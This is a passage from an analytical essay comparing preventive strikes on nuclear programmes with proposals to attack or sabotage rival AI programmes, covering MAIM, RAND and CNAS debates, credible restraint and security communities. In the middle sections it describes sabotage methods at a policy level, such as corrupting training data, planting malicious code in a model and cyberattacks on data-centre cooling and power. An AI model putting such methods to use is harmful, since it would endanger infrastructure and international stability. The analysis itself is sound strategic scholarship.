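That figure is precise, but it dates from just before the first attack, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had no information on the stockpile and could not carry out its inspection duties, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). A month later Grossi said only that he believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). He is probably right, because removing it would be slow and hard to hide. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* explains that digging it out would take weeks if not months and require special machines and protective suits. Satellites would have a good chance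 of detecting the work.

If the whole uranium stockpile is enough for ten bombs, an attacker who destroyed 90 per cent of it, or buried that much beyond recovery, would still leave 44 kilograms, enough for one bomb. Inspectors could visit and measure the uranium before June 2025, but defence planners in Israel and the United States now have to guess how much is left.

The bombing has set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. If Iran wants a bomb, it now has to dig its enriched uranium out of the rubble and rebuild some centrifuges in secret, while its enemies watch for any sign of activity. But the bombing has also given Iran more reason to want a bomb than it had in 2024, because North Korea has one and isn't being attacked. Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraq suggests that it could take ten years to find out which effect is larger.

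Iran also retaliated, unlike Iraq and Syria. It fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2025, and in 2026 it attacked targets around the Gulf, including Amazon's data centres. Retaliation did not prevent the second war or end it quickly. Israel and the United States evidently thought they could withstand anything Iran could do without nuclear weapons, and may have thought it better to face retaliation before Iran had them than after.

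### What separated the strikes from the plans

| Case | Could the target hit back? | Could the attacker find and destroy the programme? | What happened to the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 (not attacked) | Yes, with its army and possibly against Taiwan | Only partly. Analysts expected the wrong type of bomb. | First test in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 (not attacked) | Yes, perhaps with a few nuclear weapons | Most of it, probably | Continued |
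| North Korea, 1994 (not attacked) | Yes, against Seoul | The known plants, yes | Plutonium frozen until 2002, first test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Hardly. It was at war with Iran. | Yes, one reactor | Moved underground and was near a bomb in ten years |
| Syria, 2007 | Some missiles, which it didn't use | Yes, one reactor | No known restart |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Not openly | Only some centrifuges | Recovered in months |
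| Iran, 2025–26 | Yes, with missiles and drones | Many buildings, but not all of the uranium | Enrichment badly damaged, uranium unaccounted for |

The table suggests that the threat of retaliation matters more than the statistics imply. In each of the three cases where the would-be attacker held back, the target could have started a large war or done terrible damage to an ally. Iran is the exception because it was attacked even though it could retaliate, but it could do less damage than North Korea could have done to Seoul. Seven cases are too few to prove anything, and I have left out the plans that historians know least about.

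The attacker's wealth explains very little by itself. Americans were at least ten times richer per head than the Chinese in the early 1960s, but China's nuclear programme still frightened Kennedy. The State Department was calmed by the argument that America would stay far stronger than China, which is about relative position. Israel attacked rival programmes in 1981, 2007 and 2025, and was much richer each time than the time before. If growing prosperity made states more willing to live with a dangerous rival, Israel should have become more patient. Its record is weak evidence against that optimistic view, because it is one country with an unusual history.

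The attackers do not seem to have cared much about the target's economic prospects either. Israel feared that Iraq would build a bomb, but did not particularly object to it generating nuclear electricity. This made bargains possible, because a state could give up the dangerous part of its nuclear programme and accept a substitute for the useful part, as when North Korea was offered oil and reactors. An equivalent offer is hard to think of for a country asked to give up advanced AI, if it expects AI to make it rich. It might accept a share of someone else's AI, but it would then have to trust the owner.

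### How far the comparison with AI goes

In some ways an AI programme is an easier target than a nuclear one. The largest data centres are enormous and stand in the open, whereas Iran put Fordow inside a mountain. International law also gives data centres less protection. Fuhrmann notes that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions specifically restricts attacks on nuclear plants but has no such rule for data centres.

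Israel ended Syria's nuclear programme with one raid because the programme depended on a single reactor, at al-Kibar. Iran learned from that raid, and from the earlier one on Iraq's Osirak reactor, to spread its facilities out. The United Arab Emirates now plans to do the same with its data centres. A leading AI power has many data centres, so destroying one American or Chinese site would slow a large project down without ending it.

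The biggest difference is that a trained model can be copied. Iran's uranium is dangerous because nobody knows exactly where it is, but there are only about 440 kilograms of it, and moving it takes trucks. A model file can be copied to several countries within a day. If an attacker destroys the building where a model was trained but one copy survives elsewhere, the owner needs only enough chips to run it. A strike meant to stop a particular model from existing would therefore have to come before training was finished.

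Horschig reports that strikes on nuclear programmes have worked best when they came well before a bomb was close. At that stage, the attacker also knows least about whether the programme will ever produce one. Israel, for example, bombed Osirak before Iraq had a weapons programme. Similarly, an attacker who wanted to stop a dangerous AI in time might strike while the model was still being trained, when even its developers could not yet describe its abilities.

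A nuclear bomb built ten years late is just as destructive as one built on time, so a state that wants one badly enough still has reason to start again after a strike. In a race for AI, a delay of one year might decide the outcome, which makes a strike more tempting to a state that is trying to win. A strike is much less useful to a state that wants to prevent a certain level of AI from ever being built. Iraq's second attempt to build a bomb was harder than its first, but an AI developer's second attempt would probably be easier, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed.

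The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes them far more dangerous to attack than most of the targets in the historical record. Kenneth Waltz, who thought that nuclear weapons made the world more peaceful, found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine". Fuhrmann replies that governments have considered them several times. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they landed far from it. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment at the time, and no state has yet bombed a nuclear power's weapons programme in peacetime.

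Sabotage has been used against countries that already had the bomb. Horschig's list includes Russian hacking of American nuclear laboratories and reported American interference with North Korean missile tests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American cyber sabotage of North Korea as a precedent for sabotaging AI projects. A state that wanted to slow a nuclear-armed rival's AI would probably start with sabotage like Stuxnet rather than an airstrike like the one on Osirak.

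## Proposals to attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme

A March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang sets out a plan for deterrence by sabotage called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt has run Google, and Wang has run Scale AI.

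### How MAIM would work

Under MAIM, states would respond to a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The clearest case would be a project that used AI to do AI research too fast for anyone else to keep up. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services.

The response would start quietly and become more violent only if quieter methods failed. The table gives the proposal's examples, with a rough guess at what the victim would notice.

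| Step | What a state might do | Would the victim know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, break into their phones | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Blackmail insiders, corrupt training data, make chips fail more often | Perhaps not, since training runs are unpredictable anyway |
| Open cyberattack | Disable cooling systems or power stations, delete code | Yes, but perhaps not who did it |
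| Strikes | Bomb data centres or their power stations | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, even without a treaty, because sabotaging an AI project is so much easier than protecting one. A single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A data centre that normally takes two years to build might take six to ten underground, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

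"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. Governments would put large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear in advance what they might do at each step of an escalating dispute. The model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

According to the paper, if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more chips can outproduce its rivals, so its growth is itself a reason for them to worry. The authors don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want the benefits of more capable AI to accept inspections, which would let them develop it with less risk of sabotage.

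Drexler's scores for two great powers suggest that the prospect of abundance makes threats of sabotage much more effective, but only between states that expect to receive their share. He scores cooperation at 95 for a state and dominance at 100. If a sabotaged bid for dominance leaves the state with nothing, the bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent, so a rival with even a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the project can deter it. If the state expects its rival to cheat, so that holding back is worth only 40, the bid is worthwhile at any chance of success above 40 per cent. The rival then needs at least a 60 per cent chance of wrecking the project to deter it.

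### Recognising the danger in time

A threat to act at a certain point works best if both sides can tell when they are near it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM partly on these grounds in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their case, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. On this view, each side would study the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

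The risk of a false alarm would add up over the years. Suppose two countries watch each other for ten years and neither makes a bid for dominance, but each has a 10 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is making one. The chance of at least one false alarm in that time is 88 per cent.

A government could also miss a real bid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reviews the debate, drawing on critiques by people at RAND, IAPS and MIRI and a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. The critics include David Abecassis of MIRI and Delaney himself, who wrote a critique with Peter Wildeford. One objection in the review is that the United States could add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so that China never had a clear moment to intervene. Influential people in China also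 seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be taken by surprise.

MAIM's defenders can answer that vague threats also deter. NATO countries have no precise public rule for when they would shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits lay and leave time to negotiate.

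This answer works better for open attacks than for hidden ones. A Russian pilot knows when he has crossed a border, whereas American leaders might learn nothing from a training run that failed for no obvious reason. To send a warning, China would have to let them know it was responsible, and would then lose much of the advantage of acting in secret.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a single moment of danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and many discoveries to need years of testing and manufacturing before they bring a real advantage. If he is right, a state would have no good moment to attack and much less reason to do so. He adds that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not currently believe a decisive defeat is approaching.

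### Stopping a determined rival

Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MAIM might not require hitting so many, since an attacker who wants to delay one enormous training run may need to disable only a few sites. Delaney notes that computing power is still very concentrated, and he counts a six-month delay as a success. But Iran took only months to replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke, so a saboteur might have to attack repeatedly.

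Sabotage can also work by spreading doubt. If China hid malicious code in an American model, or falsely claimed to have done so, American commanders might not dare to use the model in a war.

The most thorough method on Delaney's list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage the electricity grid and electronics across the country, and might set AI development back by years. Because this would be a nuclear attack on the United States, China could more believably threaten a cyberattack, but that would be less likely to stop a project that the American government is determined to finish.

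The threat of sabotage could even speed up the race. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the strike. A government that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to develop superintelligence sooner.

MAIM also conflicts with ordinary computer security. Delaney observes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to adopt the strongest protection, because foreign intelligence services would then find it harder to watch them or interfere without bombs. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep their models away from terrorists, and a laboratory can't easily keep criminals out while leaving a way in for Chinese spies. As a possible solution, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors examine the code on site and report only whether a project breaks the agreed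 rules. Countries could then monitor their rivals without relying on weak security, though weak security would still make sabotage easier.

### Believing the threat

Delaney reduces MAIM to three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts the chance of this at about 70 per cent.
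2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these figures gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. They also imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. This last outcome could mean a war, or an American project that carries on underground. The figures are one researcher's guesses and, as Delaney acknowledges, the claims affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. But supporters of MAIM still have to consider how it might fail as well as how likely it is to succeed.

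Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, so China might think a missile strike on American data centres too dangerous even if it feared American dominance. It might hope to steal or copy American advances instead. If China threatened a strike, American officials might think it was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

Delaney treats abundance as a reason for restraint. He suggests that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from explosive growth at home and sacrifice the gains from trade. He also thinks the United States could achieve most of its aims in a world where China remained strong, so both countries would gain a lot by negotiating. Drexler similarly argues that greed isn't worth the risk.

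China would still have to rely on American leaders seeing it that way after they had won. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI that forbids it to help overthrow foreign governments or to let anyone create a version without the rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

### Why the leader may be more likely to attack

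The MAIM proposal is mostly about what a state will do if it is falling behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider the state in front. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

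A likely reason is that the two attackers would be in very different positions. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a leading power over a technology that does not exist yet and may fall short of expectations. A state with a monopoly knows how much AGI has added to its own power. It may also be able to use AGI in the attack, and its rival has nothing comparable to respond with.

This finding is a problem for the argument from abundance. The state with the monopoly would probably be growing faster than any other, and no rival would be about to overtake it, yet it would be the more likely aggressor because it had an advantage to protect. But its wealth would also give it a lot to lose in a war, which may help keep the overall risk low.

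Philip Root's RAND models of the AI race also suggest that the prospect of growth may not restrain states. In these models, sabotage can be each side's best choice even though cooperation brings more growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals, because these give states a stronger reason to cooperate than shared growth does.

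RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what the United States should do if a Chinese company reached AGI first. How seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China depended on how large and lasting they thought the first mover's advantage would be. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. The exercise shows how a forecast about technology can change what people are prepared to do, but not how often real governments would attack.

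### Three ways to prevent an attack

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on AI into denial, punishment and reassurance.

Denial means convincing a rival that an attack would fail. A government can hide, guard or harden its data centres, or build spare ones. The American AI industry is already hard to cripple because it is large and varied. But the defender must pay for most of these measures before any attack, and a rival can choose whichever weak point remains. Denial also works badly against cheap attacks, because a state may try a hack that costs almost nothing even if it is unlikely to succeed.

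Punishment means threatening to hurt an attacker more than it would gain from the attack. Retaliating in kind may not be enough, because the state that is behind has less to lose. Suppose one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. If they wreck each other's programmes, the rival loses its 20 per cent chance of dominance but escapes an 80 per cent chance of being dominated. The leader would have to threaten something that its rival valued more than its AI programme, and the rival might doubt that the leader would carry out the threat over a minor act of sabotage. The rival need not fear punishment if nobody can prove that it was responsible.

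Reassurance means making peace look better than an attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its leaders despaired at the alternative. To reassure China, the United States might share some AI technology, be more open about its plans, or deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable. A promise to share abundance would help most here, but Mueller warns that a state can later withdraw such benefits. He thinks they work best if they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, so that each side has something to lose every year.

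A state can't pursue all three fully at once. Burying a data centre protects it but removes the vulnerability that might have reassured a rival. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Mueller thinks extra capacity and better methods of tracing cyberattacks involve fewer of these trade-offs, because they protect their owner while posing little threat to others.

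Mueller lists "explosive economic growth" among the supposed benefits of AGI that could make falling behind look intolerable. Since leaders act on what they believe about AGI, he advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military and coercive power. The American government has little control over how AGI is described, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims. Their promises of an economic revolution may also convince Chinese leaders that they are about to lose.

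Mueller suggests, however, that China's leaders could be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected China to put it to better use. They would then have more to gain from spying on American laboratories than from destroying them.

### Preparing to live through the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare for the AI race to go badly, rather than rely on winning or slowing it to stay safe. Under their strategy, AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A country confident that it can survive a rival's initial advantage has less reason to attack before the rival gains it.

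Mazarr favours a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would share information about common dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would keep up with the other's technology and protect its own power grids, networks and data centres. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because both sides had a secure second strike, so neither had a good reason to strike first, whereas under MAIM each side stands ready to do so.

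Hendrycks and his co-authors would dislike the protection in both plans because it makes sabotage harder. If only the threat of sabotage prevents a bid for dominance, as they argue, a well-protected country could race ahead without fear. But threatening sabotage risks war to prevent something unlikely if Mazarr is right that AI will not bring sudden dominance. They disagree mostly about how suddenly AI will shift power.

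If resilience added 20 per cent to the $670 billion that America's largest technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026, it would cost $134 billion a year. AI-enabled abundance would make that easy to afford, but the companies would have to pay before it arrived. Mueller expects them to resist if they are not convinced of the need.

### What CNAS recommended and how the news travelled

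Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama White House, wrote the August 2026 report on superpowers and AGI for CNAS. He recommends rehearsing how Washington might step in against a Chinese AGI project, but he does not recommend an attack. He also cautions that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

In a report quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that the state that is behind could sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The report, as cited in the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead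 to war.

Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, which the South China Morning Post reported. According to a Chinese account of that story, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), he urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He also admitted that for decades American intelligence agencies had not been organised to steal technical secrets. This admission supports the critics who doubt that either side would know enough about the other's AI to choose the right moment to act.

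The news coverage gave much more prominence to bombing than the recommendations did. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), mentions only strikes, although the summary beneath it is about espionage and cyber options. Wilkins put the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" under his headline. The title of the Chinese account calls the idea extremely reckless and says the think tank proposed "military strikes", though the article notes that a think tank's report is not government policy. Chinese officials who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that Americans were planning an attack.

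William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, said that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack them over how China might or might not use them. CNAS describes economic growth as one route to power, so a data centre built only to make China richer could still worry American planners. Bombing it would also destroy some of the wealth that was supposed to make war unnecessary.

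## How rivals could come to stop fearing one another

Hardened data centres and threats of sabotage may help a state live with a dangerous rival, but they don't make the rival less frightening. Two other approaches might reduce that fear. A state that expects to lead in AI could promise restraint and try to make the promise believable before it has the power to break it. Or two rivals could gradually stop planning for war with each other, as the United States and Britain did in the twentieth century.

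### What a promise of restraint would have to cost

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. This restraint would still allow the United States to build advanced AI and become far stronger than everyone else. Patell and Guest argue that restraint is in the country's own interest, because a preventive war would badly hurt it even if it won. The Cold War offers some precedent, since the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that kept the standoff stable over forces better suited to winning.

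Talk is cheap, so a promise has to come with a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that it would be humiliating to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to go on funding that work |
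| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Valuable assets that a third party holds |

Suppose the United States would lose 50 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 50 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 1,050, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. It would therefore bear any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would, so the rival would learn nothing from seeing the United States bear one.

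Tied hands and reducible costs can also work without the rival knowing which kind of government it faces. If breaking the promise costs more than 1,000, even an aggressive government will keep it.

It is hard to think of a penalty that large, since growth could make any fine trivial and a dominant state could probably ignore foreign anger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since America could also outgrow its rivals peacefully and be admired for it, but they doubt this would be enough.

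Motives can also change as power grows. In one model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being trampled. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate a 10 per cent chance. If American dominance is two presidential elections away, that allows a risk of only about 5 per cent at each election.

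### Chips held abroad and weapons that lock

The measures America could take soon are mild. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a bigger say before any first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

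Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for AI-designed weapons, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were close.

One of the more drastic ideas Patell and Guest consider is that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike money in a bank, the chips would be useful while they served as a hostage, so they could stay there indefinitely, and their number could grow along with the American AI industry. But the United States might seize the chips as it attacked. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres also show that a third country could destroy them. And the US government, which has spent years restricting where advanced chips can go, would hate the idea.

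Other measures, which Patell and Guest call *foreclosure guarantees*, would make domination physically difficult. In the 1980s Drexler proposed one of these, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would have to recognise an attack correctly even if its owner or an enemy was trying to fool it. A missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's airspace is much simpler, because it only has to detect its location. But it could not be used to retaliate against that country, so a nuclear power could hardly fit such a shutdown mechanism to the missiles it relies on for deterrence.

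Rivals might also fear one another less if their AI systems lacked the skills needed for domination, or refused to use them. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, and Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had only a small effect. A model that does ordinary research could invent something with military uses, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A rival would need to verify that the model was safe in all these ways, and that no other model existed in secret.

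Patell and Guest conclude that if a rival is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, making a promise of restraint credible is very hard and might take a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They find the task much easier when the rival has realistic doubts. Suppose the costs are the same as before, but the rival sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an even chance that America would get it. The chance of American dominance is then one in four, so the rival can tolerate a 40 per cent chance that a dominant America would trample it, instead of 10 per cent.

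A rival is likely to fear America less while it doubts that America can become dominant. Each American breakthrough would reduce that doubt, so America's promise not to exploit its lead would have to become more credible just as the temptation to break it grew. But the promise need not last for ever. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, the promise has to hold only until then.

### Communities that have stopped preparing for war

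Americans feel safe from British missiles without needing a lock on them. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called a group of states a *security community* if there was "real assurance" that its members would not fight one another. The members of an *amalgamated* community merge under one government, as the American states did, while those of a *pluralistic* community stay independent. They found that pluralistic communities were easier to create and preserve, because members gave up less of their autonomy.

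*How Enemies Become Friends* (Kupchan 2010) lists the conditions that Deutsch thought helped states stop fearing one another: a shared threat, a strong state willing to lead, compatible values, and governments that responded to one another's needs. Deutsch expected trade, travel and communication to contribute most, by gradually producing a "we feeling".

Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998) and divided the process into three stages. In the *nascent* stage, a common danger or another shared interest brings states together. In the *ascendant* stage, they deal with each other more often and build joint institutions, which change how they see each other. In the *mature* stage, they trust one another, share an identity and take it for granted that they will settle disputes peacefully.

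Kupchan agrees with much of this but thinks Deutsch got the order wrong. In his cases, economic integration usually followed the easing of a rivalry. The process began when a state with too many enemies conceded something valuable to one of them. If the other side responded in kind, both became more restrained. Business ties and friendly feeling grew only after that. The stronger side usually moved first, partly because a concession from a weak state looks like surrender.

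### Britain and the United States after 1895

In 1895 Britain and Venezuela were arguing over the border of British Guiana. President Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration, and in December he told Congress that the United States would draw the border itself and resist any British attempt to cross it. Some people in Britain and the United States talked of war.

The crisis happened even though Britain and the United States were among the richest countries in the world, both had elected governments, and Britain bought about half of America's exports. They had almost no joint institutions, and in 1897 the Senate rejected a treaty that would have sent future disputes to arbitration.

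Britain gave way within weeks of Cleveland's message because it had more dangerous problems elsewhere. France and Russia were colonial rivals, and in January 1896 the Kaiser infuriated the British by congratulating the Boers on defeating a British raid in southern Africa. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere* describes Britain as overextended, and weaker than the United States there. Kupchan thinks London wanted only to reduce its commitments in the region and was not yet seeking a lasting friendship.

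Britain made further concessions in 1901, when it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America, and in 1903, when the British member of a tribunal sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* counts Venezuela, the canal and Alaska as complete American victories that caused little resentment in Britain. "Complete" is slightly too strong for Venezuela, because America made Britain accept arbitration, but the arbitrators awarded Britain most of the land in 1899.

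America responded, though more by changing its attitude than by conceding territory. Britain had been friendly during the Spanish-American War of 1898, and Burton argues in *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain* that the friendship could hardly have succeeded without Roosevelt's support. By 1906 British troops had left their last garrisons in Canada. Politicians and newspapers in both countries had begun to talk about common Anglo-Saxon blood and to say that a war between Britain and America would be fratricide.

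Britain's accommodation of the United States is an encouraging case because Britain was the declining power and so had a motive for preventive war. By economic historians' estimates, the American economy was about the same size as Britain's in 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913. Britain did not fight while it still had the stronger navy, partly because the United States was an ocean away and could not easily threaten Britain itself, and partly because the change took forty years.

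Germany was also growing richer in those years, and it too traded heavily with Britain. But it built a battle fleet just across the North Sea, and Britain prepared to fight it. The American navy was growing as well, but it alarmed the British far less. Both rivals were growing in similar ways, so prosperity can't easily explain why Britain's relations with them went in opposite directions.

Trust between Britain and the United States came long after the first concession. In 1930 the American army and navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain that included invading Canada. Planners prepare for many wars they don't expect, so the plan doesn't prove that anyone was afraid. But Kupchan counts the absence of war plans as one sign of a stable peace, and he thinks the two countries didn't form a true security community until about 1941, when they had a common enemy.

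### France, Germany and American protection

After 1945, France and West Germany were reconciled much faster, under very different conditions.

| | Britain and the United States | France and West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Rich and trading heavily before the 1895 crisis | Still recovering from the war in 1950 |
| Democracy | Both had elected governments during the crisis | West Germany's was a year old in 1950 |
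| Shared institutions | Almost none until the 1940s | A joint coal and steel authority from 1952 |
| Common enemy | Not at first | The Soviet Union, from the late 1940s |
| American protection | None, since America was the rival | Troops and aid came before reconciliation |

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a joint authority. The average West German was probably still poorer than the average German had been in 1938, so wealth can't have made the plan possible. Most of the postwar boom came afterwards, and it made the arrangement popular and gave both countries more to lose.

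Robert Schuman hoped to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible" by putting their coal and steel industries under shared control. Coal and steel were then the raw materials of both prosperity and war, much as computing power might be now. Neither country could easily build up an arms industry in secret if the other helped to run its steel mills. Two AI powers could try a similar arrangement with chips.

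But West Germany accepted the plan as a defeated and partly occupied country, and American soldiers protected France in case the plan failed. Kupchan left such postwar reconciliations out of his main set of cases for a similar reason, calling peace that results from defeat and occupation somewhat "artificial". Neither the United States nor China will join a chip authority on those terms.

### Peace among the leading powers

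Jervis (2002), in *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace*, argued that the United States, Western Europe and Japan had become a security community in which war was unthinkable. These were the world's most developed and powerful states, which in earlier centuries would have been natural rivals. He attributed the change to the heavy losses modern war would bring, the gains from peace and the values that prevail among the members.

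Prosperity adds to the gains from peace, which gives optimists some support. *Jervis* (2008), a set of reading notes on Robert Jervis's address, quotes his conclusion that the security community proves "the possibility of uncoerced peace without central authority". If he was right, rich states need not fear each other just because no authority stands above them.

Realists, who think that power and security drive world politics, credit nuclear weapons and American dominance with ending the fear between old rivals such as France and Germany. Nuclear weapons are probably the less important of the two, because they also deterred the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting, yet those countries still spent forty years preparing to destroy each other. American dominance is a stronger explanation, because West Germany and Japan did not need nuclear weapons of their own while America defended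 them, so their neighbours had less to fear.

The realist explanation gives little hope that rivals in the AI race will stop fearing one another. The United States could reassure France about Germany because it was stronger than both and stationed troops in Europe. No country is in a position to do the same for the United States and China.

### Greenland

American behaviour towards Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, strained this community. The United States and Denmark are rich democracies and NATO allies, and a 1951 agreement lets American forces operate bases on the island. Yet in January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland.

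That December, Denmark's military intelligence service noted that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. In January 2026 several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland, and Trump threatened eight of them with tariffs unless Denmark agreed to sell the island. Later that month he said he would not use force and dropped the tariff threat.

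The dispute over Greenland ended in a signed agreement on 22 September. The agreement followed a months-long standoff and repeated threats of annexation, which Trump justified on national security grounds (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). He had announced that America would get "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.*, 2026).

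The agreement's text is much less dramatic. The preamble of the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. According to the Dispute Index's *Trump's Greenland 'permanent control' claim* (2026), the agreement has no end date, sets procedures for American access, and bars states outside NATO from building military installations in Greenland unless all three governments agree. It was to take effect only after the necessary parliamentary procedures.

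The United States and Denmark did not fight, and the agreement left Greenland under Danish sovereignty. Jervis's security community survived to that extent, but its members are supposed to find war unthinkable, and Danish officials had to consider the possibility for about a year. Shared wealth did not prevent the threats. Better access to bases would probably have satisfied the United States if security had been its only motive, so its demand for ownership looks at least partly greedy in Glaser's sense.

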